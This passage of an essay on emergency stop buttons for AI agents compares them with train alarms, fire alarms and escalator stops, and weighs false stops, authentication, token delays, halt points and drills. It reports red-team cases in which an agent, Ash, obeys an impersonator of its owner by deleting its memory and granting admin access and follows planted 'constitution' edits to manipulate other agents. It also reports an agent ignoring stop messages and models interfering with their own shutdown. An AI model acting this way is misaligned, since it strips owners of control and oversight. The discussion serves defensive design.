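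Later counts are less clear about motive. Greater Anglia classed most of its passenger alarms over five months of 2021 as malicious, but 13% came from passengers who wanted help, according to RailStaff. The radio site Rayo's *Passengers 'pulling the cord' delay trains* (2022) counts "incorrect" alarms on South Western Railway, a category that includes mistakes. Rayo's *Incorrect use of alarms caused 30 hours of delays in six months* describes one from a passenger who felt anxious, which delayed the train by five minutes.

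| Company and period | Alarms counted | Total delay | Delay per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Anglia, 2018 | 219 without reason | about 4,100 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Greater Anglia, 1 April to 4 September 2021 | 89 of all kinds | 1,032 minutes | 12 minutes |
| South Western Railway, December 2021 to May 2022 | 176 incorrect | 1,825 minutes | 10 minutes |

Much of the delay comes from finding out what happened. On South Western Railway, the guard has to walk through the stationary train to do this while other trains wait behind it. Staff could check a software agent much faster if the person who pressed the button had typed a reason.

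These rates are a guide only to casual misuse. To misuse a train's stop, a passenger has to be on board, in front of witnesses, and can delay only that train and the ones behind it. But someone with a short script could press an agent's online stop button thousands of times from another country.

### False fire alarms

Far more false fire alarms come from mistakes than from pranks. Fire services in England attended 252,162 false alarms in 2025 (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, *Fire and rescue incident statistics, year ending December 2025*, 2026).

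| Cause of the false alarm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment, including accidental activation by people | 169,153 | 67.1% |
| Someone who honestly believed there was a fire | 77,302 | 30.7% |
| Malice | 5,707 | 2.3% |

The same services attended 175,918 real fires, so they had about 14 false alarms for every 10 fires. The public accepts this because a missed fire is much worse than a wasted trip. Malicious alarms fell by 16% over ten years, while all false alarms rose by 19%. The figures cover only alarms a crew attended, so they leave out any hoax the call handler recognised, and they don't separate telephone calls from alarm buttons.

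Even perfect protection against malice would therefore have prevented only one false fire alarm in 44. Better detectors and clearer information would prevent more. On trains, by contrast, deliberate misuse was most of the problem in 2021. One likely reason is that stopping a train lets the passenger get off, while a false fire alarm seldom benefits anyone. An operator deciding whether to let any bystander press an agent's stop button should ask who would benefit from stopping it. People who owe money, for instance, would benefit from stopping an agent that collects debts.

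### Washington's unadvertised buttons

Washington's transit authority feared pranks, so it did not advertise its escalator stop buttons until a rider died. Perez takes this account from a March 1989 Washington Post article.

Hiding a stop button is a poor safeguard because it hinders rescuers more than pranksters. A prankster has time to look for an unmarked button, but someone watching a rider choke has only seconds. Signs don't guarantee a rescue, as the unused button at Davis station showed. There seems to be no published count of pranks in Washington before and after the signs went up, so the officials' fear may have been justified. But the pranks would have had to injure many people to outweigh a death.

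In a later accident in the same system, in October 2018, a customer in a wheelchair rode up an escalator at Columbia Heights station and fell backward from the top. The escalator then dragged the customer up from the bottom until a bystander pressed the emergency stop, according to WMATA's *Customer Fatality at E04* (2019), the transit authority's report on the death. The report calls the bystander "an unidentified customer".

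A prankster can be just as hard to identify. Perez points out that when everyone present may press a button, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible. In one of the cases he cites, *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co.* (1997), a Maryland court refused to infer from an escalator accident that the operator had been negligent. So someone hurt by a needless stop may have no one to claim against.

### Why a stop must carry no other power

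A false stop does much more damage if the person who orders it can also give the agent other commands. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, describes such a case. The researchers tried to misuse language-model agents that had email, file storage and accounts on Discord, a chat service. One researcher kept asking an agent, Ash, for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris.

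The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris". Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID did not match that of Ash's owner and refused again. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name, Ash had no record of its earlier suspicions and accepted the name and tone as proof of ownership. It obeyed an order to shut down, deleted the files holding its memory and tool settings, and gave the researcher administrative access.

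Several researchers tried and failed to pose as the owner before one succeeded. These were single cases, so they don't show how often such a trick would work. After a shutdown alone, Chris would have had to spend some time restarting the agent, but the other commands removed Ash's stored memory and took control of the agent away from Chris.

If one channel carries every command, the operator has to protect it against misuse of the most dangerous command, which means keeping bystanders out. A separate channel that can only stop the agent needs much weaker protection. A wiki bot's shutoff page is an example, since a stranger can't use it to make the bot delete or publish anything.

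Ash also relied on a file that an outsider could edit, but it read the text as instructions, whereas the wiki bot compares text with a single word. The results were much worse. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and kept the ability to change the text. When the researcher later added a "security test day" on which Ash should try to make other agents shut down, Ash sent one of them a manipulative email. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed them from the server.

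A bystander's stop should leave the agent's files, instructions and permissions unchanged. It should also preserve the logs, because otherwise someone who had misused the agent could press stop to destroy the evidence.

In another case in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher had a real grievance because Ash had named them in a public post without consent. The researcher rejected each remedy as too small until Ash agreed to leave the server. More than an hour later, Chris reversed this with a single message. A button that suspended Ash's public posts would have addressed the complaint without cutting off Ash's other users.

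Owners make false stops too. An owner whose two agents were answering each other took one down, believing they were stuck in an endless loop, but a user had been prompting them every few messages. Restricting the button to owners would not have prevented this mistake.

### What each safeguard costs

Some safeguards make pressing slightly harder, such as a cover that people must lift before they can press a fire-alarm button. IFSEC Global (2016), a trade publication, reports that research by BRE, a British building-research organisation, found protective covers could reduce false alarms by up to 17%. A stop link could similarly open a page that names the agent and asks for confirmation. This takes a second or two and prevents accidental presses, though it won't stop someone determined to misuse the link. It also departs from the machine-safety standard, which requires a single action to be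 enough.

If a service already identifies its users, as a wiki does, logging who pressed the button takes the witness no extra time. Staff can then ask what the person saw and recognise repeat offenders. But logging can put people at risk if they have reason to fear the operator or the agent. TomWikiAssist wrote a complaint about an editor who had tried to stop it, and Shambaugh was attacked merely for rejecting a code change. To protect these people, the platform could keep the log and pass on the reason for the press but not the name.

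Requiring a registered account keeps out casual pranksters, which is why Wikipedia lets operators semi-protect their shutoff pages against vandals. But it also stops some people who see a fault from pressing the button. Suppose ten people see a fault and each has an independent 20% chance of pressing. The chance that at least one does is 89%. If only three have accounts and the rest don't register, it falls to 49%. The requirement does the least harm when nearly everyone affected already has an account, as a bank's customers do.

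Fines punish misuse without slowing down a genuine press. Greater Anglia warned passengers of fines of up to £1,000, but how well fines deter misuse depends on how often offenders are caught. If the company caught one offender in 50, a £1,000 fine would cost the average offender £20, which could be less than a taxi back from the wrong station. The later figures don't clearly show that the warnings worked. The 89 alarms in 2021 amount to about 207 a year, even though the pandemic kept many passengers at home, but they include alarms from people who wanted help.

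A fine can also deter honest witnesses, so the rule should punish only bad faith. London's railway byelaws forbid using an emergency system "without reasonable cause", which allows for reasonable mistakes. Fines do little against someone using an anonymous account in another country.

Rate limits are better suited to online attacks. An operator could allow each account one stop a day, but an attacker could easily evade this by opening more accounts. A cap on the total time that strangers can keep the agent paused is harder to evade, but an attacker could use it up with false stops just before a real fault, leaving witnesses unable to stop the agent. Limits should therefore apply only to presses that staff have judged unfounded, and staff should always have their own stop that doesn't count toward the cap.

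Limiting the scope of each press reduces the harm of a false stop. For example, a supplier could hold its own payment while the agent continued to pay everyone else. If three suppliers objected within ten minutes, the whole run would pause. However, the agent could repeat the same error elsewhere until the third objection. A wide stop would prevent this but can also block legitimate work, as with the text signals that kept GPT-5.2 from finishing most legitimate tasks.

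A short pause instead limits how long a misused stop lasts. An agent could pause for ten minutes after a stranger's press and then resume unless staff confirmed the stop. Railways divide the decision in a similar way, since passengers can raise the alarm but drivers and controllers check whether it is valid. Resuming automatically keeps a prank at night from stopping the agent for long, but a faulty agent also resumes if nobody is watching. Under the alternative suggested earlier for a customer's button, the agent halts if nobody answers. That is safer when the harm is irreversible, but it makes an unanswered prank much more disruptive.

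Commands that can do lasting damage should require strong authentication. Ash had to infer who was speaking from the conversation alone. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions, but note that this works only on one platform, and they consider cryptographic or multi-factor checks more secure. A separate program should make the check, so that nobody can persuade the agent to skip it. An owner who has lost a phone or key may be locked out, but if the ordinary stop needs no authentication, they can still halt the agent and regain access later.

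Restarting needs more protection than stopping, because a wrongful restart puts a faulty agent back to work. Under an offshore drilling rule, only a designated person may decide to resume work. The same rule for agents would prevent an impatient user from undoing a justified stop. It would also make a false stop last until that person is available, so it works best once staff have confirmed the stop. Until then, a bystander's pause can expire automatically.

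### When an open button is worth having

Opening the button to more people is worthwhile when

faults per year × extra harm avoided per fault > extra false stops per year × cost of each false stop

"Extra" here means compared with leaving the button to staff, so the left side excludes faults that staff would have stopped just as quickly, and the right side excludes false stops that staff would have made anyway.

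In an example with invented figures, a wiki bot renames categories at 10 edits a minute and goes wrong four times a year. An open shutoff page lets someone stop it two hours sooner than its operator would, which prevents 1,200 bad edits each time. If a volunteer needs five seconds to reverse each edit, the page saves 100 minutes per fault, or 400 minutes a year. After a false stop, the operator takes five minutes to check the bot and restart it, and the delay does no harm. The page therefore saves time overall if it causes fewer than 80 false stops a year, even if a prankster stops the bot every week.

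Mistakes matter more in a company's payment run. In this example, which is also invented, an agent pays 6,000 invoices each working day at 20 a minute. Every supplier receives a payment notice with a stop link. Once every two years, the agent starts paying the wrong accounts. The average payment is £500, and the company permanently loses a fifth of the money, or £2,000 a minute. Suppliers stop the agent 15 minutes sooner than staff would, which saves £30,000 per fault, or an average of £15,000 a year.

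A full halt interrupts the batch, and staff need four hours to work out which payments went through before they can restart. Each false halt costs £5,000 in late fees and staff time. The link is therefore worth having only if it causes fewer than three false halts a year. The agent sends 1.5 million notices a year. If suppliers misused the link as often per notice as Greater Anglia's passengers misused the alarm per journey, it would cause about four false halts a year and lose money.

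A pause that keeps the batch intact changes the result. Suppose each pause costs £50 in staff time and delay, and staff answer four out of five alerts within ten minutes.

| What a supplier's press does (invented figures) | Yearly saving from real faults | Average cost of a false press | Break-even number of false presses a year | Net result with four false presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts the run until staff restart it | £15,000 | £5,000 | 3 | Loss of £5,000 |
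| Pauses the run, which resumes if nobody answers | £12,000 | £50 | 240 | Gain of £11,800 |
| Pauses the run, then halts it if nobody answers | £15,000 | £1,040 | 14 | Gain of £10,840 |

The pause that expires saves less because staff miss a fifth of the real faults. The pause that becomes a halt catches those faults, but a fifth of the false presses turn into £5,000 halts. With only four false presses a year, the two save almost the same amount. If each fault did twice as much damage, the pause that becomes a halt would save more, £25,840 against £23,800.

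An attacker who pressed the link once a day would cause 250 false presses a year. That would slightly exceed the limit even for the cheapest design, and would cost the company £260,000 a year under the pause that becomes a halt. The company would then need to limit how often each supplier can press the link, or let each press stop only that supplier's own payment. Either change would leave the link available to everyone else.

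## Does the agent halt once the button is pressed?

The agent may keep running even if someone presses the button in time and for a good reason. Its program may not recognise the press as a command to stop, or the press may halt one part of the system while the rest keeps working.

### Why Yue's messages did not stop the agent

The best-known example is the incident with Yue's inbox, but all the public evidence for it comes from Yue. TechCrunch could not independently verify the incident, according to its article as reposted in PoweredByAI's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026). Later accounts, such as Krebs on Security's (2026), rely on the same posts and screenshots. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete the emails.

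A change to OpenClaw fits Yue's account. The three orders in the screenshots were "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". A version numbered for the day after Yue's post added phrases that abort a run when sent as the whole message. OpenClaw (2026) lists "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among the additions, and "Stop don't do anything" appears in the current documentation, OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. The release notes don't mention Yue, but such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If none of the three phrases was on the list that evening, the program would have passed them to the model as ordinary messages, though a bare "stop" might have worked.

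The current version still depends on exact wording. "Stop deleting my emails" is not on the list of stop phrases, so by default it would only steer the current run, starting at the next model call. An owner can change a setting so that every new message aborts the run, but then a message that adds a small detail also aborts it. To end a background process, the owner has to separately ask the agent to run a kill command, which again relies on the agent to comply.

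According to IBTimes UK, after Yue killed the processes, the agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. That promise gave Yue no more control than the original instruction to wait, which the agent had lost.

### Stops that do not depend on the agent

Yue's messages could stop the agent only if its program acted on them. A wiki bot's shutoff page also depends on the bot's own program, but the code that checks the page is short and has few ways to go wrong. Killing the program from outside, revoking its keys or blocking its account works even if the program doesn't act on a stop request.

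Operators have another reason not to rely on an agent's obedience if it runs on a language model. In controlled experiments reviewed by Perez, some models interfered with their own shutdown. However, the scenarios were artificial, the models often suspected a test, and nobody knows how common this is in real use.

Some operators have the agent's program check a flag before each action, so that ordinary code stops the agent regardless of what the model outputs. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, built such a flag for a simulated agent and argued that it must sit where the agent can't change it. The demonstration keeps the flag in an environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts. A running program has its own copy, so changing the original would not stop it, and the program can overwrite the copy. In a real deployment, Hemingway would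 use a shared database or a similar service, where the running program could read a changed flag but couldn't overwrite it if the agent had no write permission.

The demonstration also lets the agent continue if the flag is missing, whereas the shutoff-page code shown earlier exits. Hemingway generally advises choosing controls that stop the agent when the controls themselves fail. Deleting the flag and watching what happens is an easy way to find a detail like this, which is easy to miss when reading the code.

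### Six places to halt an agent

Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent, each with its own owner and its own gap.

| Where the halt acts | Who usually controls it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's supplier | The program carries out instructions it has already received |
| Access to tools | The operator | The program retries, uses another tool or finds another route |
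| The program's server | The operator or a cloud company | The program starts again elsewhere; the model still serves other programs |
| The model's servers | The model's supplier | The program keeps running, and tool calls already under way go through |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips already in use keep running, since export controls only govern who acquires them |
| The power | The data centre or electricity company | Equipment elsewhere keeps running, and all earlier effects remain |

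An agent that orders stock for a furniture shop might start ordering far too many chairs. If the model's supplier stops its output just after the model has requested 500 more, the program that carries out the model's requests can still place that order. If the shop closes the agent's account with the wholesaler, the program might email the order instead. Shutting down the program's server is more thorough, but many companies run software that automatically restarts crashed programs, and it may treat the shutdown as a crash.

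Stopping the model's servers would cut off every other customer who uses the model, and the shop can't do it. Shutting down the processors or the electricity would be an even less targeted response to a problem with chairs. Those measures matter more when someone has to stop a very large system, or one whose program nobody can find. Cutting the power may also corrupt the logs that investigators would need afterwards.

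For a small agent like this one, the shop should kill the program, disable whatever restarts it, and revoke its keys. Together these steps cover most of what each would miss alone. None of them cancels the chairs already on order, so somebody has to phone the wholesaler.

A group of agents may have a seventh weak point, the channel they use to coordinate. During the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Closing that channel would have made it harder for them to coordinate, though each could have carried on alone. A halt can also miss related systems. OpenAI's halt missed another version of the model.

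Perez found no law in force that provides for a halt at several places at once. Someone ordering a stop therefore has to work out which places matter and who controls each one. Feldgoise and colleagues note that combining several broad measures takes more coordination.

### What continues after the press

Even a halt at the right place may not take effect immediately. An access token can keep working after the agent's permission is revoked, as in Okta's procedure, because many services check only that the token is genuine and has not expired. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute and has a token valid for another hour can take 20 × 60 = 1,200 more actions. If hour-long tokens are the only delay and someone presses the button at a random moment in a token's life, the agent can take 600 more actions on average.

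Five-minute tokens would cut the maximum to 100. The agent would need a new token 12 times an hour, and a failure in the issuing system would halt healthy agents within five minutes. A service could instead check the token with the issuer before every action. That would stop the agent almost at once, but it would add a lookup to each action and leave the agent just as dependent on the issuer.

Copies of the agent and queued actions add to the total. Suppose the agent has two identical copies, each with its own token and the same rate of 20 actions a minute. The original has also left 150 emails with a mail service, which will send them within the hour.

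| What staff do | Further actions in the next hour |
|---|---|
| Revoke the first agent's permission, but not its token | 1,200 + 2,400 + 150 = 3,750 |
| Kill the first agent's program | 2,400 + 150 = 2,550 |
| Kill all three programs | 150 |
| Kill all three and empty the mail queue | 0 |

In the first row, staff have done what many people would call switching the agent off, but almost two thirds of the later actions come from copies they didn't touch. The activity ends only in the last row. Even then, recipients still have the messages sent before someone pressed the button, and staff can only send a correction.

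The figures also show why a bystander shouldn't have to choose what to stop. Someone who receives a wrong email can't know about the copies or the queue. The operator has to connect the stop link to all of these in advance, or at least to any that could repeat the same error. A false stop is then more disruptive, so this wider connection suits a short pause better than a full halt.

### Coming to rest in a safe state

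An abrupt halt can do harm in everyday work as well as in trading or chemical plants. Suppose a clinic's agent moves an appointment by cancelling the old time and then booking a new one. If someone stops the agent between those steps, the patient has no appointment, and the error may go unnoticed until the patient arrives.

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez points out that the Act neither defines the term nor explains how a system reaches that state. A software agent that has stopped running is in a safe state only if nothing it scheduled will start later, its keys no longer work, its logs survive, and staff can see which tasks are half finished so that they can complete or reverse them. If the agent did urgent work, such as passing patients' messages to a nurse, someone must also take that over.

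Chemical plants are commonly designed to move towards a safe state automatically when they lose power or the control signal. A software operator could copy this with a gateway that lets the agent act only while the gateway receives a regular signal to continue. The agent then stops if the monitoring fails, but a brief network fault will also halt an agent that was working properly.

The operator can also let the agent finish its current task before killing it. With a 30-second deadline, an agent making 20 actions a minute can take at most 10 more, which is enough to rebook the patient. Something outside the agent must enforce the deadline, so that a task that never ends can't postpone the halt. If an attacker may be controlling the agent, or if the current task is the harmful one, staff should halt it immediately. A bystander can't judge whether either is true, so the safer default is to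 let the agent finish if it handles appointments, but to halt it immediately if it makes payments that nobody can recover.

A safe halt may still leave serious damage. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent would not restart the plants, which would take days to recover. The operator of such a system needs a reserve supply as well as a stop button.

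### Passengers who saw no response

Someone who presses a stop button also needs to know that it has worked. On 25 August 2013, a stop worked on a London Underground train, but passengers put themselves in danger partly because they had no sign that it had. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch describes the incident in *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014).

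A train was leaving Holland Park station when smoke from a faulty motor entered the cars. A passenger pulled an emergency alarm, and the train halted after about five metres, with part of the first car in the tunnel and the rest of the train beside the platform. The doors stayed locked. The driver used the alarm's intercom to ask passengers in one car what was wrong. They reportedly shouted that there was a fire, but the driver heard "fight".

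Passengers pulled seven alarms in almost three minutes. The driver had trained only for single alarms and mistook the later ones for the first one sounding again. When a driver acknowledges an alarm, the words "driver aware" light up below the handle, but only in the car where someone pulled it. The intercom also reaches only one car at a time. The driver wrongly believed everyone on the train had heard him, while passengers in other cars waited for an announcement and heard none.

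The first person climbed out 100 seconds after the train stopped. About 13 people, including children, got over the barriers between the cars and onto the platform, at the risk of falling onto the track. Station staff opened one set of doors after about three minutes, and the driver opened the others after just under four. Nobody reported an injury. The passengers had been in almost no danger from fire, and the smoke seems to have ended when the train stopped.

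RAIB blames the panic on the smoke, the locked doors and the lack of visible staff on the platform, as well as the silence. Smoke alone doesn't seem to explain it, since passengers reportedly stayed calm three months later at South Kensington, where a train produced heavier smoke. The driver also had a good reason for the delay. Part of the train was in the tunnel, where people stepping out could touch a live rail, so the rules required the driver to investigate before opening any doors. Passengers might have waited more patiently if someone had explained this to all of them.

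The comparison with software has limits, because a customer who stops a billing agent isn't trapped in a smoky train. But a customer who gets no response may reasonably assume that the button is broken. They might press it again, ask others to press it, or cancel a bank card that was never at risk. Repeated alarms also distract the person dealing with the first. At Holland Park, five more alarms interrupted the driver while he was talking to passengers and the control room.

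A good acknowledgement reports separately that the press was received and that the agent has stopped. A customer who stops a billing agent might first read that the company has received the request and paused new bills, and a minute later that the last bill went out at 2:14 pm and that 30 already in the post will still arrive. OpenClaw does this in a limited way. According to help text in *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, its stop command also halts any sub-agents that the run has started, and the reply includes how many were stopped.

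The second message should be based on the records of the service the agent was using, such as a mail server's log of outgoing messages. A reply from the agent is weaker evidence, because the program can report that it has stopped while a copy keeps working. A false confirmation may be worse than none, since the person who pressed the button will stop watching. Feldgoise and colleagues list verification among the questions officials must settle before ordering a shutdown. Perez found that the EU Act requires companies to notify one another and the authorities about risks, but doesn't require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped.

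At Holland Park, control-room staff could see on camera that people were climbing out of the train. They repeatedly tried to tell the driver, who had left the cab for about two minutes without a handheld radio. A company's acknowledgement system has the same weakness if the only employee it notifies is busy at another computer.

### Stop times and drills

Independent measurements of how long deployed AI agents take to stop are hard to find, and perhaps nobody has published any. Hemingway tested a simulated agent. KILLBENCH counted how often agents halted but did not time them, and the ISACA survey collected estimates from staff. The withdrawal of Fable 5 took almost five hours from the government's letter, but that includes the time Anthropic spent deciding how to comply, so it is a poor measure of the switch's speed.

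An operator can run a drill to measure how long its agent takes to stop. Someone presses the button a bystander would use while the agent is doing harmless work at its normal speed. The delay is the time from the press to the last action recorded by the service the agent is acting on, which may be well after the dashboard shows that the agent is off. The drill should include at least one copy of the agent and one queued job, since these are easy to forget. Running it once at night would also show whether anyone responds to the button then.

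A stop button that passes a drill can fail later because the systems around it keep changing. An operator may move the agent to a new server, give it another account or replace the service that issues its tokens, and the only employee with permission to press the button may leave. The agent still works normally after these changes, so there is no sign that the button has stopped working. Knight Capital's Power Peg function used a counter to determine when to stop. Knight moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, and discovered seven years later that it no longer stopped.

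Safety engineers estimate the effect of testing with a simple approximation:

chance the stop is broken when needed ≈ breakages per year × years between tests ÷ 2

The approximation divides by two because a breakage happens, on average, halfway between tests. Suppose an agent's stop silently breaks about once every four years. The chance that it is broken in an emergency is about 12% with a yearly test and about 1% with a monthly test. If nobody tests the stop, the chance that it has broken at least once within four years is 63%. The approximation works only when breakages are rare compared with tests, and it assumes that each test finds every fault and that someone repairs it immediately.

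Attackers can also interfere with the stop. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later called Triton, built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Had it worked as intended, the plant might have run normally until an emergency and then failed to shut down. A drill can expose this kind of tampering if it tests the real control rather than a copy.

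People's skills decay as well. The driver at Holland Park had 20 years' experience and had handled five alarms since 2009, apparently all single ones. London Underground's refresher training covered nothing more complicated. RAIB recommended a review of the alarm's design on that type of train, and its *Recommendation(s) Status* lists the recommendation as implemented by the end of 2015.

On 5 May 2023, smoke entered another Underground train as it left Clapham Common station, and an alarm again stopped the train partly in the tunnel with its doors closed. RAIB's *Report 03/2024* (2024) says about 100 of the estimated 500 passengers got out by themselves. Railway Gazette reports that some left through windows people had broken, and that staff began opening doors only about four and a half minutes after the train stopped. London Underground had used Holland Park as a training example for years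 before dropping it from the syllabus. Andrew Hall, the chief inspector of rail accidents, thought the lessons "may well have begun to fade", according to RailAdvent's *Report released into uncontrolled evacuation of London Underground train*.

Two incidents aren't enough to establish how much the missing training contributed, and the second train was on a different line. But a lack of training could plausibly cause similar problems with software. Staff who stop an agent once every few years will have forgotten the order of the steps, and others will never have stopped one. A drill on the live agent interrupts useful work, so a company may prefer to practise on a test system. That teaches people the procedure, but it won't reveal an expired permission on the live agent, so the live agent also needs an occasional test at a quiet hour.
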